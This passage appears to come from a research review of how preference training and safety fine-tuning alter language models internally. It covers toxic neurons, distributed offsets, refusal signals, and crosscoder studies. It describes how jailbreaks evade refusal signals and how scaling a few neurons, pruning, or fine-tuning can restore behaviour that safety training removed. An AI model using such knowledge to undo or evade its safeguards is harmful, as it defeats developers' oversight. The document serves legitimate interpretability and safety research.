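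Lee and colleagues also tracked the probability of one swear word across the model's layers. They took 295 prompts for which the original model's next token was that word and applied the logit lens, which decodes the residual stream at each intermediate layer as though it were the final one. In the original model, the steps that raised the word's probability most were all MLP blocks, which fits the idea that MLP neurons supply the toxic vocabulary. The same blocks raised it far less in the corrected model.

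### Small changes that add up

DPO barely changed the model's weights, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons. Every parameter in the corrected model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the original. The average size of the difference was below 10⁻⁵, except in the final layer that converts the residual stream into token probabilities, where it was below 10⁻³.

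Yet the average activation of the most toxic neurons, measured over 20 generated tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts, dropped clearly after DPO. An activation is f(x·k), and k had barely changed, so the drop must have come from a change in the input x.

To describe the change, Lee and colleagues define the activation region of a key vector as the set of residual streams that make its neuron fire:

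γ(k) = {g : f(g·k) > 0}

They define the offset as the difference between the two models' residual streams on the same prompt, measured in a given layer after attention and before the MLP block:

δ = x(after DPO) − x(before DPO)

At layer 19, the offset pointed in much the same direction across prompts, and neuron 770's activation fell along with it. The layers of the next three most toxic neurons showed similar patterns. The toxic neurons are intact, but DPO seems to have learned to move the residual stream out of the regions that trigger them.

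Changes too small to notice could together move the residual stream far enough, because the 19 layers before layer 19 contain 77,824 value vectors and each can contribute a little. The researchers compared the direction in which each of these vectors had moved during training with the direction of the offset. They expected the two to match, but most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in nearly the opposite direction to the offset.

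This happens because GPT2-medium's activation function f, GELU, gives slightly negative outputs for moderately negative inputs. An input of −1 gives about −0.16. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, so most activations are small negative numbers. Multiplying a value vector by a negative activation reverses its direction, so a change that points away from the offset ends up adding to it.

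In the toy model from the first section, the bypassed model's input fell from 2 to 0.2 because 180 earlier neurons each lowered it by 0.01. Suppose each of those neurons is inactive, with an activation of −0.1, and training has raised the first number of its value vector by 0.1. Its contribution then changes by −0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01. Together, the 180 neurons lower the input by 1.8, even though the first number of every value vector rose. If each value vector started with length 1 and the change was at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between its old and new versions would be 0.995, in line with what Lee and colleagues measured.

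The reversal follows from how gradient descent works. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, so a small move along −g lowers the loss. A neuron with activation m and value vector v adds mv to the stream. The gradient with respect to v is therefore mg, and a step of size η changes v by −ηmg. This changes the neuron's contribution by m × (−ηmg) = −ηm²g. Since m² is never negative, the contribution moves along −g whether m is positive or negative. When m is negative, the value vector has to move along g to produce this change.

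With plain gradient descent, the factor m² would also make barely active neurons contribute very little to the offset. Lee and colleagues used RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. This evens out the steps and may be part of why so many barely active neurons contribute to the offset. They report only one set of training settings, so their results can't show whether it is.

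Lee and colleagues consider a distributed offset a natural solution for DPO, which has to make the model avoid toxic outputs while keeping its other behavior close to the original's. Spreading the change over many vectors leaves each one almost as it was. But they measured the offset only on prompts chosen to elicit toxicity, so it is unclear how selective it is. The offset depends on neurons being inactive, and most neurons are inactive on harmless text too, so the same small changes should also shift the residual stream there. The increase in perplexity from 21.7 to 23.34 would fit a mild shift on all text, though it could have other causes. In the preprint of their paper, Lee and colleagues ask whether updating only the network's bias terms, which are constants added whatever the input, could reproduce the effect. If it could, the correction would be a fixed push that moves all activity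 away from the toxic regions, with no need to detect a toxic prompt first.

### Turning the neurons back up

If the toxic neurons are intact but no longer triggered, making them easier to trigger should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to T and multiplied their key vectors by ten, changing nothing else.

| GPT2-medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
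|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| After DPO, seven key vectors scaled tenfold | 0.458 | 23.30 | 0.195 |
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |

Amplifying seven of the model's 98,304 neurons returned toxicity to its original level. Perplexity on Wikipedia text did not rise, so these neurons must stay mostly inactive on ordinary prose. Perplexity also did not fall back to its original 21.7. All of DPO's changes remain in the scaled model and still raise its perplexity, but the amplified neurons overpower their effect on toxicity.

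Lee and colleagues describe the scaling as enlarging the activation regions, but by their definition it would not, because multiplying k by ten never changes whether x·k is positive. It would only make the neuron fire more strongly on inputs already inside the region. However, their equations leave out the bias, a constant that each GPT-2 neuron adds to x·k before applying f. With a bias of −1, an input with x·k = 0.5 gives −0.5, and the neuron stays off. After tenfold scaling, the same input gives 5 − 1 = 4, and the neuron fires. So the scaling probably both strengthened weak activations and switched on some neurons that had been just below their threshold. For either effect to occur, the corrected model's residual stream must still have pointed partly along the toxic keys, although the offset had reduced that signal.

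The test is good evidence against erasure. If DPO had destroyed what the seven neurons write, or the later layers' ability to turn it into words, activating the neurons more strongly would not have produced toxic text. But the test can't distinguish a bypass from a wrapper, because in the toy model, scaling the key tenfold also overwhelmed the later layer that was cancelling the neuron's output. The evidence for a bypass is that the toxic neurons in GPT2-medium fired less after DPO, whereas in a wrapped model they would fire as strongly as before.

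The experiment lacks a control needed to show that the drop in these neurons' activations caused the drop in toxicity. The table gives the original model's toxicity with its normal keys, but not with the same seven keys scaled tenfold. In the toy model, the same scaling made the original model's push ten times as strong. If scaling would have raised the original GPT2-medium's toxicity to, say, 0.7, then the close match between 0.458 and 0.453 reflects the choice of ten as the multiplier. A multiplier of five might have fallen short of the original level, and twenty might have overshot it.

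A more serious problem than the size of the multiplier is that amplifying these seven neurons, which write swear words, would have produced swearing even if DPO had left them alone and reduced toxicity entirely through other neurons. The scaling shows that they *can* make the model toxic, which was already likely from the subtraction experiment, but not that quieting them made it less toxic. Testing that requires quieting the neurons in the original model by as much as DPO did and measuring how far toxicity falls. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) ran that test on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

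### A different route in Llama2

Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama2-7b and did not find the offset. Llama2 uses gated linear units instead of the plain MLP blocks in GPT-2. Each value vector's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream. One of these numbers passes through an activation function and acts as a gate, because when it is near zero, the product is too.

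DPO reduced Llama2's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. As in GPT2-medium, every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. For the most toxic value vectors, both the gate and the factor it multiplies fell, but the researchers did not find the pattern of earlier value vectors shifting against the offset. They do not say what lowered the gates. The weights that compute each gate barely changed, so the residual stream feeding them presumably shifted here as well, from an unidentified source.

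Reactivation also had a weaker effect in Llama2. Fixing the gates at 1 for eight toxic value vectors raised toxicity to 0.217, recovering about 36% of what DPO had removed. Multiplying the other factor by three raised it to 0.244, recovering about 48%. Either reactivating a few more neurons or using a larger multiplier would have restored the rest, or much of the reduction in Llama2 had another cause. DPO also did more damage to Llama2's general quality, lowering F1 from 0.227 to 0.194, and neither intervention restored it.

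The evidence that toxic vectors stay intact comes from two models, but the evidence that a distributed offset bypasses them comes only from GPT2-medium. This matters because the reversal of direction depends on GELU's small negative outputs, and many later models use gated units like Llama2's.

### Refusal as an added signal

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on the counting experiments, studied safety training more directly in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They asked what makes a model refuse harmful requests and why jailbreaks get around the refusal. They built an artificial language in which a request has two parts, an operation ("design") and the material to apply it to ("a bomb"). Whether a request is safe depends on the combination. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are fine, so the model can't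 learn to refuse by spotting a single bad word.

In the artificial version, the operations are fixed substitutions of one token for another, and each request applies two of them in sequence to a string generated by a grammar. The researchers trained small six-block transformers, with about 3 million parameters, to carry out all such requests. They then fine-tuned the models to keep carrying out the safe requests and answer every unsafe one with a single repeated token, the equivalent of "I can't help with that". They compared SFT on the desired answers, DPO, and an unlearning method that lowers the loss on the desired answer while raising it on the unwanted one. Each method ran for 10,000 iterations at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

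After SFT, DPO or unlearning, the activations for safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The researchers measured the separation by how much closer each request's activations lay to the average for safe requests than to the average for unsafe ones. It was wider after DPO and unlearning than after SFT, and wider at the higher learning rate. The unsafe cluster also became narrow, with one direction accounting for about 62% of its spread, as measured by singular values, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

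The researchers traced this separation to the change in the MLP weights. Let W₀ be the first weight matrix of an MLP block before safety training and ΔW the change that training made to it. In Lee and colleagues' terms, the rows of this matrix are the key vectors, so ΔW alters how strongly each neuron responds to a given input. Two properties of ΔW stood out in the last two blocks:

- It writes mostly in directions that W₀ can't produce. In linear algebra, these directions make up the left null space of W₀.
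- It responds to unsafe requests and has close to no effect on safe ones.

A two-neuron example shows how these properties fit together. Let the input be (u, h), where u carries the content of the request and h signals harm. The original matrix ignores h and sends u to both neurons, so their values are always equal. Safety training adds a ΔW that contributes (0.5h, −0.5h). A safe request (2, 0) still gives (2, 2), while an unsafe one (2, 1) now gives (2.5, 1.5). The difference between the neurons is a new signal, and later layers can learn to refuse whenever it exceeds, say, 0.25. The original matrix still contributes (u, u) to the result.

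The measurement shows that the *new* part of the output lies outside the range of the old matrix. It doesn't show that the old weights now ignore unsafe inputs, although the paper's abstract could suggest this by describing the result as aligning unsafe inputs with the null space of the weights. Some of the effect is due to geometry. The matrix takes 192 numbers and produces 768, so its outputs can fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and the part of a random vector in the other three quarters would be about 87% as long as the whole vector. Almost any change would therefore give a high figure. The comparison with a model that the researchers fine-tuned to follow ordinary instructions is more informative, because its weight change lay much less in the null space than those from safety training.

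Jain and colleagues also measured how much small changes in the input affect the model's most confident output. Safety training made the models less sensitive on unsafe requests and more sensitive on safe ones, with the largest drop on unsafe requests for DPO and unlearning. This would be expected if the models give the same refusal to every unsafe request.

### How jailbreaks get through

If a model refuses because of an added signal, a request that doesn't produce the signal should get through. The researchers built artificial versions of three kinds of jailbreak. The first combined a safe operation with an unsafe one, and the second mixed safe and unsafe material. The third replaced a familiar operation token with an equivalent one that had not appeared in safety training, much like translating a harmful request into a language that safety training covered poorly. The results below are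 for the higher learning rate.

| Method | Safe requests carried out | Unsafe requests refused | Mixed operations succeed | Mixed material succeeds | Unfamiliar token succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.9% | 99.8% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 98.6% | 99.6% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 99.8% | 99.9% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

The three methods look equally good on ordinary unsafe requests. The jailbreaks show that the capability survived all three, since a model can't carry out the forbidden operation correctly 96% of the time without it. DPO and unlearning helped against mixed operations, but hardly at all against the other two attacks. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe requests, and ΔW had little effect on those activations. In the two-neuron example, a jailbreak would be an input like (2, 0.2). The difference between the neurons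 is then only 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the model complies.

The researchers also intervened on the weights directly, replacing W₀ with W₀ + αΔW, where α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 gives the model after it. The clusters moved steadily apart as α rose from 0 to 1.5. For models trained with SFT, raising α above 1 increased resistance to jailbreaks with little harm to performance on safe requests. The example suggests an explanation, since at α = 1.5 the difference for the input (2, 0.2) is 0.3, which is over the threshold, and safe requests still produce no difference. Raising α above 1 did not bring the same benefit after DPO or unlearning.

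Moving an SFT model's weights in a straight line toward those of an unlearning model gradually lowered the success rate of jailbreaks without reducing performance on safe requests. Adding the ΔW from one of the stronger methods to an SFT model also made it more robust. So the methods seem to have made compatible changes, though SFT did not go as far. This favors treating the correction as an added component that one can strengthen, weaken or copy between models. These results would be hard to explain if each method had reorganized the network in its own way.

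To check the results on real models, the researchers compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and 500 unsafe short instructions. The clusters appeared in both chat models. In Llama-2, the weight changes again lay largely in the null space of the original weights, and activations moved further from the original model's activation space for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. However, Meta did not release a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning but no safety training, so the comparison starts from the pretrained model and measures the combined effect of both. Some of the separation may come from learning to follow instructions. The jailbreak success rates and most of the interventions come from the 3-million-parameter models.

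### Offset and wrapper compared

Jain and colleagues say their finding fits with Lee and colleagues' and suggest that unsafe activity spreads over less of the toxic regions after safety training. They did not identify toxic neurons or measure those regions, so this remains an interpretation. In both studies, as in the counting experiments, training left the original capability largely in place and changed the network very little. The two studies differ on where the change is.

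| | Counting models | GPT2-medium after DPO | Artificial safety models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the change | A few neurons or weights, usually in the second half of the network | Tiny shifts in value vectors across many earlier layers | A few directions in the MLP weights, studied in the last two of six blocks |
| Effect on the old machinery | It runs, and the wrapper alters its result | It receives a weaker input | It runs, and an added signal leads to refusal |
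| What brings the old behavior out | Deleting 5 to 15 neurons | Scaling seven key vectors tenfold | Requests that produce activations like those of safe ones |

No small group of neurons holds the offset, so the pruning that revived the old skill in the counting models would probably fail on GPT2-medium. Lee and colleagues did not try it.

Lee and colleagues conjecture that a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, explains why ordinary fine-tuning produces a wrapper and preference training produces an offset. Preference methods like DPO are derived from an objective that rewards preferred answers and penalizes KL divergence from a reference model. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. They suggest that the penalty discourages any weight from moving far, so the model spreads its correction thinly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can make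 large changes in a few late layers. Yang and colleagues, who found the same cosine similarity of 0.99 for value vectors in all four of their models, also consider KL regularization the likely reason.

The conjecture is plausible, but the penalty applies to output probabilities, not directly to the weights, so a wrapper and an offset that produced the same output probabilities would incur the same penalty. If KL divergence favors the offset, it must do so indirectly, perhaps because a large change to a few neurons tends to disturb unrelated outputs more than small changes to thousands.

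The training schedule may also be a cause, since about 1,700 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would leave most weights close to where they began under almost any loss function. But a low learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because some of the counting models trained at the same nominal rate for 10,000 iterations and still developed small wrappers. The counting models also had to learn to produce new answers, while GPT2-medium mainly had to avoid some old ones.

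The artificial safety models come closest to a direct comparison, because SFT, DPO and unlearning were all applied to the same network and only DPO uses a reference model. All three produced a small ΔW that acts mainly on unsafe inputs, so the KL penalty isn't necessary, at least for that pattern. But the study did not test for a distributed offset in the earlier layers, so it can't show whether the penalty affects how widely a correction spreads.

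Lee and colleagues ask what would happen if alignment training could update only the late layers, or only newly added layers. Either restriction would make the correction a wrapper while keeping DPO's loss. A complementary experiment would train GPT2-medium on the same toxic and non-toxic pairs, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, but with the unlearning loss, which has no reference model. If the offset still appeared, the KL explanation would be wrong.

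## The redistribution view: small shifts across all neurons

Yang and colleagues measured how much of the drop in toxicity came from toxic neurons becoming less active, which Lee and colleagues had not done. The share was below a quarter in GPT-2 Medium and in three newer, larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They propose instead that DPO shifts nearly every MLP neuron a little, and that these shifts add up to less toxic text. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper, joined them for the version published in 2025.

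They reused Lee and colleagues' recipe for training pairs and their test prompts, but scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, so their scores aren't comparable with the Perspective API scores in the previous section. They tuned the weight of the KL penalty separately for each model, between 0.02 and 0.1, to protect perplexity and F1. Since all four models had some penalty, the study can't show whether the penalty spreads the correction out.

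### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They picked a set of neurons in each pre-DPO model, fixed their activations at the averages those neurons have after DPO, and then let the model generate text. They computed the averages over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens for each. If DPO works by lowering these neurons' activations, the patched model's output should be nearly as clean as the corrected model's.

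The toxic set is the 256 neurons whose value vectors lie closest to the direction of a toxicity probe. In GPT-2, patching them lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore account for 0.080 of DPO's 0.335 drop, or about 24%. In Llama, they account for 0.008 of a 0.255 drop, or about 3%.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
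|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

A stricter definition counted a neuron as toxic only if at least one of the ten tokens nearest to its value vector was toxic. That left 59 neurons in GPT-2 and between 3 and 14 in each of the other models. Patching them explained 19.7% of the reduction in GPT-2 and under 2% in the other models.

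Earlier versions of the study gave other figures. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a workshop paper, switched off the most toxic neurons and attributed 31.8% of the reduction to them. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024) put their share at 4.9%, by measuring how much each neuron writes along the probe's direction. The estimate depends on the method, but in every version these neurons account for less than a third of the reduction.

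Patching with averages also flattens each neuron's activation across tokens. A neuron that fires at 5 on one token in twenty and at 0 on the rest averages 0.25, so the patch makes it fire at 0.25 on every token. Some of the change in toxicity may come from this flattening rather than from DPO's shift. Patching the original model with its own averages would measure the effect of flattening separately, but Yang and colleagues do not report that control.

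### Four combinations of sign

To find the rest of the effect, they computed how strongly each neuron writes along the probe's direction T, before and after DPO. For neuron i this is

mᵢ (vᵢ·T) / |T|

where mᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ its value vector. A neuron can write toward T with a positive activation and a value vector that points toward T, or with a negative activation and a value vector that points away. Sorting the neurons whose toxic writing fell by these two signs gives four groups. In the invented examples below, (vᵢ·T)/|T| is 1 for vectors that point toward T and −1 for vectors that point away.

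| Group | Value vector points | Activation, before → after | Toxic writing, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP (toxic-aligned, positive) | Toward T | 2 → 1.9 | 2 → 1.9 |
| TN (toxic-aligned, negative) | Toward T | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.10 → −0.12 |
| AP (anti-toxic, positive) | Away from T | 2 → 2.1 | −2 → −2.1 |
| AN (anti-toxic, negative) | Away from T | −0.12 → −0.10 | 0.12 → 0.10 |

Lee and colleagues looked only at TP neurons. AN neurons are easy to overlook because they are nearly inactive and their value vectors point away from toxicity. But their activations are slightly negative, which reverses the vectors and adds a little toxicity that DPO can remove by moving the activations closer to zero.

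DPO reduced the toxic contribution of 58% of GPT-2's neurons and of 52% or 53% of the neurons in the other models, and increased it in all the rest. The total reduction and total increase were both large and nearly cancelled, leaving a small net reduction that made the text less toxic. The individual shifts were mostly small, averaging from 0.66% of the activation in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral.

The four groups reveal less structure than their names suggest. If a value vector barely moves, its neuron can write less toxicity only by firing less when the vector points toward T, or by firing more when it points away. The pattern that Yang and colleagues plot, with activations falling in toxic-aligned neurons and rising in anti-toxic ones, therefore follows from selecting neurons that came to write less toxicity.

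The group sizes also look like chance. In Llama, each group holds between 24.4% and 25.5% of the selected neurons, close to the 25% expected if neurons fell into the four groups at random. In GPT-2, the two groups with negative activations hold 90%, but 87% of all GPT-2 neurons had negative activations to begin with. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was between 0.001 and 0.004, and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random. This is hard to reconcile with a net reduction, which needs some tendency in the right direction, but a very weak tendency summed over hundreds of thousands of neurons might be enough.

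The labels also depend on using a single direction for toxicity. In GPT-2, the researchers extracted three directions from the 128 most toxic value vectors, for strong curses, milder insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of value vectors pointed toward at least one of these and away from another, almost exactly the 75% expected if each vector's alignment with the three directions were random and independent. So a neuron's place in the four groups gives almost no information about its function.

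The previous section left open whether a distributed offset can form in models with gated units, such as Llama2. In these models, the value that the gate multiplies can be positive or negative. About half of the neurons in Llama-3.1, Gemma and Mistral have negative activations, and many of these can be large. Small shifts can therefore accumulate across positive and negative neurons in gated models too, without depending on GELU's slightly negative outputs.

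### Patching half the network

The evidence that DPO works through a diffuse change comes from patching the groups in sequence. Each row below adds one group to those already patched.

| Toxicity | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
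| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The evidence is clearest in Llama, where patching all of the roughly 61,000 TP neurons lowered toxicity to 0.488, the same score as patching only the 256 most toxic neurons. Nearly all of the reduction came from the other groups. In GPT-2, the largest single drop in toxicity, from 0.407 to 0.216, came from adding the AN neurons, which an analysis of strongly firing neurons would exclude.

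Patching all four groups leaves out every neuron that DPO moved toward toxicity, so it should reduce toxicity more than DPO does. It did in GPT-2 and Mistral, but it recovered only about 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and about 94% in Gemma. Attention heads may explain the shortfall, since the patches change only MLP neurons, or averaging may have discarded prompt-specific shifts. F1 fell in all four models, for example from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2. As a check, Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that DPO had moved toward toxicity, and toxicity rose in every model. In GPT-2 it reached 0.853, but log perplexity nearly doubled, so the text had probably degenerated too.

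### Editing activations without training

If many small, coordinated shifts are enough, it should be possible to make them directly. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons into the four sign combinations using the original model and the probe, but no information from DPO. They ranked the neurons by similarity to the probe, took the top 55%, and multiplied the activations of TP and AN neurons by 0.99 and those of TN and AP neurons by 1.01. All four edits reduce writing along T.

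| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity, editing | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |
| Log perplexity, DPO | 3.15 | 2.69 | 5.15 | 2.01 |
| Log perplexity, editing | 3.08 | 1.96 | 4.56 | 1.77 |
| F1, DPO | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| F1, editing | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.202 |

Editing matched DPO's toxicity in Llama and produced lower toxicity than DPO in the other three models. It had lower perplexity but worse F1 than DPO in all four. Editing 80% of the neurons lowered toxicity much further, to 0.045 in Llama, but also reduced F1 further.

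A change of 1% can do this because the edits all act in the same direction. Suppose 100,000 neurons each change their contribution to toxicity by 0.01. The total change is 1,000 if every change is a reduction, but typically around 3 if the signs are random. DPO's shifts are much closer to random, so the same amount of movement reduces toxicity far less.

The method needs no weight updates, but that may matter less than it seems. If each neuron stays in the same group for every token, multiplying its activation by 0.99 is the same as multiplying its value vector by 0.99. One could therefore write the correction into the weights, and the old and new value vectors would have a cosine similarity of exactly 1.

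Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the probe with a vector that is simpler to compute, the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words such as "hello" and "peace". At the same setting of 55%, this left toxicity higher than DPO did in all four models. Editing more neurons brought toxicity down to DPO's level, but at 80% Llama's log perplexity rose from its original 1.94 to 5.82.

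The editing experiment shows that small, coordinated shifts are sufficient to reduce toxicity, but it is weaker evidence that DPO works this way. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer also reduces toxicity, to 0.310 in GPT-2 and 0.335 in Llama, and nobody takes that as a description of DPO. The patching results are stronger evidence of how DPO works because they use activations that DPO produced.

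### What remains of the bypass account

These results overturn the claim that DPO works mainly by quieting a few toxic neurons. They do not suggest that DPO deletes anything. The value vectors barely moved in any of the four models, so each neuron still writes nearly the same thing when it fires. The results are also consistent with Lee and colleagues' scaling experiment, which showed only that the toxic neurons can cause toxicity.

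The offset that Lee and colleagues measured still exists under the redistribution view, but it plays a different role. A shift in the residual stream reaches every later neuron, not only the toxic ones, and part of it can reduce toxic words directly, without passing through any toxic neuron. In the toy model from the first section, this view would mean that thousands of neurons, including the one with key (1, 0), pushed toward special-casing, and that training slightly trimmed or countered many of them.

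### Similar activations, different features

Both studies infer from cosine similarities near 1 that little has changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) gives a reason for caution about that inference. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned model, separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling tools. Each run used 2,000 examples except tool calling, which had 50. He compared activations on held-out examples before and after training, at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26.

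The cosine similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.960. Chopra also passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a set of 262,144, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The autoencoder was trained on the original model and stayed frozen. Measured on its features, similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.557 for logical inference and to about 0.707 for both mathematics and refusals.

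Both measurements can be right. Suppose an activation of (10, 1, 0) becomes (10, 0, 1) after training. The large first number keeps the cosine similarity at 0.99. An autoencoder first subtracts a constant, which might be (10, 0, 0), and the remainders (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0. But the autoencoder may also exaggerate the change, because each feature switches on only above a threshold, so a tiny shift can switch one off. Chopra also did not test whether the altered features affect what the model writes.

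He also reports that safety tuning, unlike the other tasks, disrupts more features in an early layer than in a late one, 30 versus 10. This looks like an artifact of the counting, because his method lists the ten most disrupted features for each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. On the similarity measure, safety tuning changed layer 7 slightly less than logical inference or mathematics did. The evidence that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features is weak for a similar reason, since the 40% of disrupted features that were related to code in the logical-inference run were only four out of ten.

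### Repurposed and suppressed features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns a shared set of features, each with one output vector per model, and the relative lengths of the two vectors indicate which model uses the feature. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) used a crosscoder to study SFT on worked reasoning, which improves reasoning but damages general performance. It reports that training repurposes features both models share and, separately, suppresses features found only in the base model. Amplifying the reasoning features in the base model raised its performance by 3.46%, so the base model already had some of what training appeared to add.

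The experiment also tested whether both changes were necessary by blocking gradients from reaching one kind of feature at a time. The model learned no reasoning when the shared features were blocked but still learned to reason when the base-only features were blocked, so the suppression was a side effect. A feature suppressed during corrective training may likewise have nothing to do with the correction, and a researcher could easily mistake it for the mechanism.

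*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* examines backtracking, the habit of stopping to reconsider a step, in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It traces part of this habit to a direction already present in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the direction to the reasoning model's activations makes it backtrack. According to a summary by MATS, a research training program, adding the same direction to the base model does not. Training therefore created a new pathway from an existing representation to the behavior.

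Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to disturb a model less than SFT does. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same math data. Crosscoders showed that most features stayed shared with the base model under both methods. SFT added many specialized features early in training and then stabilized, while RL made smaller changes that continued to develop. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a common-sense test fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after RL. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports the same contrast in Qwen3-14B, with substantial drift in representations after SFT and little after RL. These runs taught a skill without penalizing anything, so they provide little evidence about what RL does to a behavior it punishes.

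Counts of features that belong to only one model can also be unreliable. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes a crosscoder trained on Gemma-2 2B and its chat version. It found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them turned out not to be specific to it. The features that SFT seems to suppress were identified by the same kind of comparison and could be subject to the same error.

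### No separate subspace for safety

If a correction occupied its own small set of directions in the weights, developers could protect it during later training by blocking changes along those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the difference, which formed the candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned models further on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data, and restricted the weight changes to the candidate subspace or to the directions outside it.

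Usefulness and harmfulness rose and fell together. Adding the full change from the mixed data to Qwen-2.5 1.5B raised its accuracy on math problems from 47% to 60%, and its harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the main half of the alignment directions gave 55% and 1.80, while keeping half of a randomly generated set gave 52% and 1.68. The alignment directions affected both accuracy and harmfulness more than random ones did, which suggests that the model is generally easy to change in those directions. Removing them lowered harmfulness no faster than it lowered accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the weight analyses on a model they had safety-tuned with DPO alone and got the same results.

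They also compared the subspaces of the weight changes directly. In the aligned models, harmful and useful fine-tuning overlapped the most, although one might expect the largest overlap to be between alignment training and harmful fine-tuning, since each undoes the other. Activations showed a similar pattern, and mathematical and harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more than two sets of harmful prompts did.

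This is compatible with the artificial safety models of the previous section, in which safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters. The overlap score compares the spaces that two sets of activations span, and clusters can be well separated inside the same space. In the two-neuron example, safe requests gave activations of the form (u, u) and unsafe ones (u + 0.5, u − 0.5). The unsafe activations span a plane that contains every safe one, so the overlap is 1, the maximum, when all directions are included. Subtracting one neuron's activation from the other's still separates the two kinds of request perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "not linearly separable", which is a stronger claim than this measure supports. Their result does show that the directions safety training uses are not reserved for safety, which is enough to defeat defenses that block off a subspace.

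### Editing a few components

The experiments above predict that deleting the neurons responsible for toxicity would remove much less of it than retraining does. Switching the most toxic neurons off entirely achieved less than a third of what DPO achieved, and in Llama, moving 61,000 toxic-aligned neurons to their corrected values had almost no effect. Pruning can also undo a correction. Yang and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues (2024) in which deleting 3% of a model's parameters removed the effect of its safety training, though in a model with 7 billion parameters that is still 210 million weights.

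Editing along a direction works better than editing components. Yang and colleagues' 1% edits touched more than half of the network and needed only one vector to determine which way to move each neuron. Toxicity may be an unusually easy case, because a few swear words define much of it and the vector is simple to obtain. Special-casing a test has no comparable vocabulary, so a developer would need a probe that tracks it reliably. Ponkshe and colleagues' results point to another drawback, since a direction that carries an unwanted behavior may carry wanted ones too. The drop in F1 after activation editing would be consistent with this overlap.

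Yang and colleagues also conclude that DPO leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked", so that a small disruption anywhere in the model might bring them back. They did not test this, and the arithmetic supports only part of it. Random damage should do little to a correction made of many small contributions. In the bypassed toy model, cheating returned only after the loss of 14 of the 180 neurons. But if changing activations by 1% in a consistent direction can remove most of a model's toxicity, a similarly small change in the opposite direction could plausibly restore it, and gradient descent on the wrong data would produce such a coordinated change.

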